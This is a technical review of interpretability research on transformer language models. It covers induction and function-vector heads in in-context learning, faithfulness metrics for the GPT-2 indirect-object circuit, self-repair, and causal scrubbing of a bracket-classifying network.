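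The case that induction heads cause in-context learning in large models therefore rested partly on examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples from the correct category in an invented classification task. The researchers argued that a mechanism for matching identical tokens could extend naturally to matching similar ones. They also argued that large and small models probably worked in the same way because they developed so similarly.

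The table shows how "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades its own evidence for the claim that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. A dash means the paper gives no grade.

| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
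| Changed architecture | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| Examples of abstract matching | – | – | Plausibility |
| Analysis of the mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Similarity of small and large models | – | – | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues also described a rival explanation, in which the model reaches a point in training where it learns to combine heads in different layers. Several mechanisms would then become possible at once, and in large models the others might matter more than induction. The researchers did not close the question prematurely, since they reported this rival and graded each claim separately. Their grade of "medium" still seems generous for large models, where they had not removed any heads.

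### Function-vector heads as a rival cause

A specific competing explanation appeared in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which describes attention heads that carry a compact summary of the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding this summary, called a function vector, to the residual stream can make a model do the task without any examples in the prompt.

To find the heads responsible, researchers average each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and insert the average at one head:

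function-vector score = P(correct answer with the average inserted) − P(correct answer without it)

Some of the highest-scoring heads were also induction heads, so ablating the induction heads would also remove some function-vector heads. Other high-scoring heads attended to the examples' answers in the same way but did not behave like induction heads on random tokens.

In an invented example of the problem, a model has 1,000 heads, and researchers ablate the 20 that score highest for induction. Three of these also carry function vectors. Removing a function-vector head lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, and removing any other head lowers it by 0.1 points.

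loss from the top 20 induction heads = 3 × 5 + 17 × 0.1 = 16.7 points

loss from 20 other heads = 20 × 0.1 = 2 points

Induction contributes nothing special here, but it looks important even with random heads as a control. The ablation shows only that something in the group of 20 matters. Testing whether it is induction requires keeping the three shared heads and removing 20 induction heads that don't carry function vectors. The performance loss then falls to 2 points.

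### Ablating the two kinds of head separately

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran this test on 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. The scores were still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

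The researchers mean-ablated 1% to 20% of heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. When they ignored the overlap between the two sets of heads, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, which still reduced it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the accuracy curves for function-vector and induction heads converged, partly because the two sets increasingly overlapped.

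They then ablated induction heads while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads alone. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads alone still reduced accuracy substantially. The gap between the two results widened with model size, and in the smallest model both kinds of head had similar effects.

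This helps explain an apparently conflicting result. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating a small share of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B reduced performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%. After the ablation, examples in the prompt also gave the models little benefit on ordinary language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such losses to heads that perform both functions. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test those two models.

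Yin and Steinhardt's own comparison also favours function vectors. Researchers identify an induction head by where it attends on random tokens, but a function-vector head by how much it helps the model give correct answers. Heads chosen for their effect on answers are likely to matter when the test measures accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads on different tasks from the ones they tested them on, which rules out heads that help with only one task but doesn't remove this advantage. Their result for induction heads is more secure because they compared those heads with random ones, though self-repair may have hidden part of the effect.

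Heads that score high on both measures remain ambiguous. Excluding them from the induction group keeps researchers from wrongly crediting induction with their effect, but these heads might still depend on induction to produce their function vectors.

### Two measures with the same name

In their 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, whereas most researchers use the term for few-shot learning, meaning better answers after a few worked examples. They distinguished these meanings and reported that the two correlate on average. Later work often cited their conclusion as an explanation of few-shot learning, which they had not measured in their ablations.

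The ranking reversed when Yin and Steinhardt used the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either type had no clear effect compared with removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the strong ablation results of 2022, which also came from small models.

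A subtraction can hide an important head. In this invented example, removing either head A or head B makes the 500th token equally hard to predict:

| Model | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Without head A | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Without head B | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

Head A seems irrelevant because removing it does as much damage early in the text as late. In measurements by Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, function-vector heads behaved somewhat like head A and induction heads like head B. The damage from removing function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. In their ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing the 9% of heads with the highest function-vector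 scores raised the loss more than removing the 9% with the highest induction scores, even late in the text, but induction heads still looked more important by the token-loss difference.

There had been a sign that the two measures were not interchangeable. The token-loss difference stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training and was nearly the same in models of very different sizes, but Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models kept improving throughout training. Olsson and colleagues had themselves warned that a constant score did not mean the mechanisms stayed constant.

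### Heads that change role during training

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and grew stronger until the end of training. Many of them had started with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads, but their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the other direction.

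They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex one. They also consider whether these heads keep performing induction alongside something else, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention is divided. They think this is less likely because function-vector heads without high induction scores also matter for accuracy. Ablating induction heads during training would test the first idea more directly.

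Ablating a finished network can't show what an earlier version relied on, so induction heads could have caused the early improvement in few-shot learning even if they contribute little to it in the finished model. Olsson and colleagues had made a similar distinction, saying their case was stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training.

Increasing induction activity does not reliably improve few-shot learning either. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short repeated sequences into the training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot performance was about the same as with ordinary text. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on simple function tasks. Ablating its top induction heads reduced its score by 19.5%, compared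 with 4.0% for random heads. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads, so this loss has the same two possible explanations as the earlier ones.

### Later confirmation and dispute

In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues repeated the separate ablations on an ordinary model, one that had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one that ran a block of layers twice. In all three, they confirmed that function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference. But removing larger shares of induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the other two models than in the ordinary one, so the importance of induction heads depends partly on how a model acquires its depth.

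How much induction heads matter also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used artificial token sequences in which the main thing to learn is repetition. Removing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads in Llama-2-7b that copy tokens from heads that copy meanings. Ablating the token-copying heads mainly impaired the model's ability to copy nonsense, while ablating the meaning-copying heads impaired its performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks.

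Heads that copy meanings make the distinction between induction and function vectors less clear. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "2+2=5". Six heads with an induction-like structure pass on "add one" instead of a token. The model followed the false pattern 86% of the time with these heads, but answered every sum correctly without them.

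Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested the connection between induction and function vectors using patterns of arbitrary tokens, such as ABA. Earlier work had found symbolic induction heads, which perform induction on the roles A and B rather than on the tokens themselves, and these largely coincided with function-vector heads. Adding a function vector to Gemma-2-2B raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86% with no examples in the prompt. When Wessel also ablated the symbolic induction heads, accuracy was still 65%, and for the pattern ABB it did not fall at all. The vector can therefore replace much of what these heads supply. But Wessel had multiplied the vector by 25, so the experiment is better evidence of what later heads can use than of what they normally receive. If the overlap is general, "induction or function vectors" is partly a choice between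 two descriptions of the same heads. Literal token copying remains a separate and less important contributor to most few-shot tasks.

Function-vector heads may not be a single group either. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, selected candidate heads by how their contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples. Some supported the correct answer and others suppressed it. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.25, removing the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29, and removing both left them almost unchanged. Ablating only the whole group would therefore have made the heads appear to do nothing. Removing the suppressing heads also raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. However, the task had two possible answers, so the model was originally only slightly better than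 guessing, and the balance between supporting and suppressing heads may be different in models that can do the task well.

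## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and its faithfulness scores

The best-known circuit in a language model also contains heads that support the right answer and heads that suppress it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found this circuit in GPT-2 small and described it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied the task that Makelov and colleagues later used for their name-order experiment, in which the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary", the indirect object.

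The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56.

### Seven classes of heads

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues found them by working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affect the model's scores for the two names, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one head sends to one later component. The other attention heads keep their original values, which isolates the patched head's direct effect on that component.

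| Class | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Pass on the same information by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
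| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the right name when the name movers are missing |

In short, the model detects that "John" occurs twice, directs attention away from John, and copies the name that is left.

Wang and colleagues tested several of these roles separately. If a name mover copies whatever it attends to, its weights should raise the score of any name given as input. For all three name movers, the input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

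They also tested whether the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the word "John" or from the position where "John" first appeared, by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the altered sentences had random names in the same order. It fell to −0.99, meaning the wrong name had the higher logit, when they kept the original repeated name but reversed the order of the first two names. Both signals affect the output, but position has the larger effect.

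The induction heads behaved as expected on repeated random tokens. But in this task, later heads use their output to locate the first "John" rather than to predict the next word. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how this happens.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit by itself, the researchers mean-ablated every attention head outside it. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no right answer. Let F(C) be the average logit difference between the right name and the repeated name when only the heads in C work normally, and F(M) the same average for the whole model. Their faithfulness measure is

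|F(M) − F(C)| = 3.56 − 3.10 = 0.46

The circuit therefore achieves 87% of the model's score.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit containing only one route would be perfectly faithful. To expose the omission, one can remove the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model:

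incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is the route in the circuit, removing K makes the circuit fail, but the model still succeeds by the other route, so this difference is large. For a complete circuit, the difference would be small for every possible K.

The third criterion, minimality, excludes unnecessary parts. Each head v should make a difference after the removal of some set K:

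minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

For example, the circuit scored 0.24 without any of its S-inhibition heads and 1.01 when the researchers restored one of them, which gives that head a minimality score of 0.77. Every head in the circuit reached at least 1% of the full model's logit difference for some K. This standard is lenient because the researchers could choose a different K for each head.

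The circuit did worse on completeness. The incompleteness score was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, but a search for the worst K found scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire score on the task. The sets found by the search mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

They also tried a simpler circuit that left out the negative and backup name movers and some of the less clear-cut heads. It had 13 heads and differed from the model by 0.1, so it was slightly more faithful than the full circuit. Removing heads at random showed that it was less complete. Someone who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to look for the other 13 heads.

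Wang and colleagues also reported that they did not know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and that for lack of time they had omitted some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads. They left the MLPs unexplained too. Removing any single MLP after the first had little effect, but removing all of them lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads move names around, but the model needs other parts to do the task.

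Finally, they used the circuit to design text that should confuse the model. If the model relies on detecting the duplicated name, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. An example is "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good ...", where the right name is Mary. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of such cases, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. The prediction succeeded, but it also follows from a much cruder explanation, that the model predicts the name it has seen less often. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

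### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, the backup name movers, had begun to copy the right name. The negative name movers had also become less negative, and one of them had begun to support the right answer.

The researchers' minimality measurements show how much this self-repair can hide. The intact circuit scored 2.62 in those measurements, lower than its 3.10 in the faithfulness test, perhaps because the two samples of sentences differed.

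| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| Two name movers | 1.91 |
| All three name movers | 2.11 |
| All three name movers and six backups | 0.81 |

Path patching had identified the third name mover as one of the three heads that most directly support the right answer, yet removing it made the circuit slightly better at the task. That result alone would make the head seem useless or harmful. The name movers' importance became clear only when the researchers also removed most of their backups.

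McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, on prompts that required factual knowledge. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the top token's score. The total effect is how far that score falls when they ablate the layer and let every later layer respond:

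total effect = direct effect − compensation by later layers

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also deprive later layers of information they need. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute much more. This compensation, which was only partial on average, is called the "hydra effect" after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

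Some of the compensation came from MLPs in late layers, which normally lower the top token's score. When an attention layer contributed less, these MLPs lowered the score less. A component can therefore appear unimportant under ablation even if the network has no spare copy of it.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. McGrath and colleagues found similar backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

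Measuring direct effects and ablating several components together can expose self-repair, but joint ablation works only if researchers know which components to remove.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked how much of the 87% reflects the test rather than the circuit. They listed six choices researchers make when ablating parts of a transformer. Each of the seven earlier papers they examined had used a different combination.

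One choice is whether to ablate heads or connections. Ablating a head changes its input to every later component, while ablating a connection changes its input to only one. Wang and colleagues had specified connections between the heads in their circuit, but they tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the score rose substantially. At the token positions specified by the circuit, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit's output typically favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because this version of the test best matches the original hypothesis.

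Other choices mattered too:

- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads.
- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions specified by the circuit.
- Scores rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages for mean ablation.
- Scores were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when the right name did.

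Even the arithmetic makes a difference. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then calculated a percentage. One could instead calculate a percentage for each sentence and average those:

percentage of averages = 100 × average circuit difference ÷ average model difference

average of percentages = average of (100 × circuit difference ÷ model difference)

Here is an invented example with three sentences:

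| Sentence | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a percentage of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.17 | 153% |

The first method gives 3.17 ÷ 3.5, or about 90%, and the second gives 153%, even though the circuit, sentences and ablation are the same. The second score is high because the model barely prefers the right name in sentence 3, so a moderate error becomes a very large percentage.

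The first method is more stable, but it hides errors that cancel. In the example, the circuit is off by 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, which is 1.0 on average, but the two averages differ by only 0.33 because the third error goes in the opposite direction. The real circuit has this problem too. Miller and colleagues found scores that varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples.

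This also happens in other models. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness scores of 3.48 and 0.07 for two circuits, where 1 is a perfect match.

Some of the disagreement between methods is legitimate because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. The program uses one of its connections only to get each token's position. That connection seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves the position information intact because positions are the same in every input, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Similarly, mean ablation in the indirect-object task preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so it tests only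 how the model selects between names. Zero ablation also tests how the model determines that a name should come next. A score such as 87% means little unless the researchers say which of these tasks they expect the circuit to perform.

### Testing the circuit against a stated standard

A faithfulness score also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. They applied them to two circuits compiled from known programs and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers, including this one. Three of the tests are deliberately strict:

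- Equivalence requires the circuit and the model to outperform each other about equally often, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points either side of 50%.
- Independence requires the rest of the model, once the circuit is gone, to have scores unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than connections added at random. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new connections and record the change in score. They repeat this thousands of times to find out how much an irrelevant connection typically matters.

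The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, which the compiled circuits passed. It outperformed the model on only 24% of sentences, though the other three discovered circuits did so on 3% to 10%. The researchers could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness.

This result need not conflict with the original minimality result, because the two tests measure different things. Wang and colleagues tested whether each head matters after some other heads are removed, while Shi and colleagues tested whether each connection matters when the rest of the circuit is in place. A backup head can pass the first test and still have connections that fail the second.

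The circuit did much better in comparisons with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of its own size, so it is clearly not an arbitrary collection of components.

However, when Shi and colleagues used resample ablation, removing the indirect-object circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, which makes no sense if damage measures importance. The anomaly disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

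### Sentences where the circuit fails

Average scores give no warning of rare failures. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, therefore looked for the inputs on which circuit and model disagree most. They measured disagreement over the whole vocabulary with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability the model gives to a token, and q is the probability the circuit gives to it. If the model gives one token a probability of 100%, the divergence is −log q for that token. A divergence of 0.59 then means the circuit gives that token a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means about 0.015%.

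These figures are the average and the maximum over a million pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair had the same place and object, and the second supplied the values for resample ablation. The worst case was more than 15 standard deviations above the average. A circuit for comparing years, also in GPT-2 small, had a maximum of only 0.60, so large failures are not inevitable.

The failures occurred on ordinary sentences. In one of the worst, Stephen and Jacob had fun at a house and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The model predicted "Stephen", but the circuit scored "Jacob" much higher. The ablation may have contributed to this error, because the sentence that supplied the replacement values had "Jacob" where the original had "Stephen". This kind of coincidence occurred in three of the ten worst cases. In the other seven, the circuit also scored the repeated name higher, even without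 such a coincidence.

Disagreement was much greater when the researchers let the two sentences have different places and objects, averaging 5.15 and reaching 14.64. They defend this harsher test on the grounds that the original explanation doesn't depend on the place or object. But Wang and colleagues had claimed only to explain the choice between two names, and in the worst of these cases the circuit mostly predicted "them". The test with matching sentences is therefore the fairer evidence against the circuit.

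uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This resembles naming a neuron from its top examples. They did go on to group all the sentences by object, and kisses and necklaces were among the worst. However, the dataset has only eight objects, and four of the ten worst cases in the harsher test involved a basketball. Nobody has yet identified the components that would make the romantic explanation more than a guess.

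They also calculated that about 1,050 independent samples are enough for such a search to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile of disagreement with 95% confidence, allowing a margin of half a percentile. The bound gives no guarantee about the worst 1% of inputs.

### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Wang and colleagues built their circuit by hand over many experiments. Researchers now often use algorithms that score every connection and keep the most important ones, which makes it possible to repeat the search and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for three tasks, including indirect objects, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index:

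J = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

Resampling the input sentences and rerunning the search produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.56 across models and tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80.

Part of the variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the researchers measured the exact effect of each connection on each input, and the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average. The fast approximations that most search algorithms use increased the relative variation, often pushing the standard deviation above the average.

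The choice of algorithm mattered even more in some cases. On the indirect-object task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two search methods found circuits of six and nine connections that shared only one connection. These circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, so the small overlap is better evidence that the searches failed than that the model has two mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that their index counts all connections equally, so a circuit could score low despite having a stable core. They also distinguish instability from non-identifiability, because more data or better estimates might remove some of the variation.

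Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for such a core using a copying task in which the model reads a sequence of words, sees the beginning again and must continue the sequence. They used common words in some datasets and rarer words in others, and obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, which could easily suggest that the models process the two kinds of words differently.

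The researchers then tested each circuit on the other kinds of words. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most circuits shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare words also suggested that the model used the same computation for both. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

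A null result like this could mean the tests can't detect real differences. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same procedure detected the difference. This control makes the conclusion much more convincing, although the tests would still miss very small differences and any that depend on token positions or on features within a component.

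Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, rather than only those the algorithm had selected, could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But in Miller and colleagues' tests of the indirect-object circuit, the stricter treatment of connections raised the score. Researchers therefore can't correct for the choice of method by assuming that it always biases the score in the same direction.

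These results come from copying and agreement tasks, so they don't establish that the varying circuits for indirect objects all describe one mechanism. There is some evidence that the circuits describe more than one. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced the indirect-object task prompt by prompt and found that different sentence templates produce systematically different circuits. The name movers kept their general role but could receive quite different internal signals.

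### What still stands

The general account of the main heads has held up well. The duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name, the S-inhibition heads influence where the name movers attend, and the name movers copy names. Separate experiments support the roles of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, and none of the later criticism overturns them. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work that found similar circuits for this task in Pythia models of different sizes. The evidence for the duplicate-token and induction heads is weaker, because it rests more on where they attend and some of the planned checks never took place.

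The claim that these 26 heads make up the circuit is less well supported. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads using a threshold they called arbitrary, and their own search found large omissions. Later tests showed that some connections are unnecessary and that the circuit gives the wrong name on some ordinary sentences. The 87% figure is correct for one set of measurement choices, but it can change under others.

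Wang and colleagues looked for evidence against their circuit, found some and published it, so they did not close the question prematurely. The risk lies in how others use the result. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses this task partly so that its findings can be compared with the known head roles, which is reasonable because those roles are the best-supported part of the result. Researchers have also used the full list of components as an answer key for grading automatic search methods. A method can then score lower for omitting an unnecessary connection, or for including a connection that the original search missed.

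## Causal scrubbing of a bracket checker and an induction circuit

Ablating everything outside a circuit can show that the circuit is enough to do a task, but not that each of its heads does what its discoverers think. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that ablation is better suited to testing claims about which components matter than claims about what information they process. In 2022, they developed a stricter test, causal scrubbing, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes the method in full. The researcher writes down what each part of the network is supposed to represent, then runs the network with every activation replaced by one that should be equivalent. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

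### How the test works

A hypothesis consists of two graphs and a mapping between them. One graph shows the network's actual computations. The other, the interpretation, is usually smaller, and its nodes compute things a person can understand. The mapping assigns each node of the interpretation to a part of the network.

In Redwood Research's example, a network reads three numbers and answers "yes" if either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D combines them. The third number and a further component, C, should not matter. One round of scrubbing might go as follows:

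1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). The right answer is "yes".
2. Start at the output and work backwards. D should represent "yes", so pick at random another input for which it should also represent "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
3. On (8, 0, 4), A should represent "greater than 3" and B should represent "not greater than 3". Pick a new input for each that agrees, such as (4, 9, 1) for A and (6, 2, 5) for B.
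4. Let A read the 4 from its new input, but take the other two numbers it reads from an unrelated input. Treat B in the same way, and run C on an unrelated input too.
5. Run D on the resulting activations and compare the network's answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

The researcher repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss. The procedure is a form of resample ablation in which the hypothesis determines which inputs may supply the replacements.

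To turn the result into a percentage, the researcher also needs a loss that represents knowing nothing. Redwood Research obtained one by shuffling the right answers among the inputs:

recovered loss = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − normal loss)

Suppose each number has a 50% chance of being greater than 3, and the loss is the share of wrong answers. The network is always right, so its normal loss is 0. The right answer is "yes" three quarters of the time, so the network is wrong with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 after shuffling.

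Now take the false hypothesis that only the first number matters. It allows any replacement for the second number. When the first number is greater than 3, the answer stays right. In the other half of cases the right answer depends on the second number, and the scrubbed network gets it wrong half the time. The scrubbed loss is therefore 0.25:

recovered loss = (0.375 − 0.25) ÷ (0.375 − 0) = 33%

The correct hypothesis would score 100%. The false one scores a third of that because the first number does matter. Scores can also be negative or exceed 100%, so they aren't literally the share of the mechanism that a hypothesis explains.

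### The bracket checker

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The network has three layers with two attention heads each. On random sequences, 26% of which were balanced, it was right 99.99% of the time.

The researchers had already studied this network informally. They thought that a head in the first layer computes, for each position, what share of the brackets from there to the end are open. Later parts of the network would then use these shares for two tests:

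- In the count test, exactly half of all the brackets must be open.
- In the horizon test, no stretch that runs to the end of the sequence may contain more open brackets than closing ones.

The sequence "())(" passes the count test but fails the horizon test, because its last bracket is never closed. Two later heads would output the result of the count test, and a third would output that of the horizon test.

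This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss, but it was wrong about the two count heads, which also respond to whether the sequence begins with an open bracket. When the researchers added this to the hypothesis, the recovered loss rose to 93%, and the loss on balanced sequences fell from 1.31 to 0.65.

They had noticed the extra check in a plot of each head's contribution to the answer. They acknowledge that the score of 88% alone would not have made clear that the hypothesis needed this correction. Few random sequences have equal numbers of both brackets and start with a closing one, so the two versions of the hypothesis rarely make different predictions. A researcher who had only the score could easily have accepted the wrong version.

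The table shows what happened as they specified more of the mechanism.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| None (shuffled answers) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Count test and horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Same, with a check of the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Same, with the source of the count heads' information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
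| Horizon test specified position by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| Same, with a corrected share of open brackets | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both tests specified in detail | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Scores fall as hypotheses become more specific because each extra claim permits more replacements. The most detailed hypothesis mixes activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. The horizon test is affected most, since a single position that wrongly signals a failure can make the network output "unbalanced". The low score of 77% led the researchers to re-examine the first-layer head. It also attends somewhat to brackets before the current position, so the shares it computes differ slightly from those they had assumed. Allowing for this raised the score to 84%.

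A control experiment shows that some of these scores depend little on the claim being tested. The hypothesis that the count heads get their information from the first-layer head scored 88%. The score was still 84% when the researchers fed that head random sequences, which left it nothing useful to pass to the count heads, so only the four-point difference supports the claim.

The final score of 72% is also less impressive than it sounds. As one of the researchers later pointed out, a program that ignored the brackets and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of only 0.573, which is a score of 87% on the same scale. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the scrubbed network gives very confident answers and the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The scrubbed network was right on 82% of sequences, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The detailed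 explanation captures something about the network but misses a good deal. The researchers suspected that another head detects some horizon failures and passes them on through one of the count heads, and they could only vaguely explain how the horizon head gets its information.

### The induction circuit

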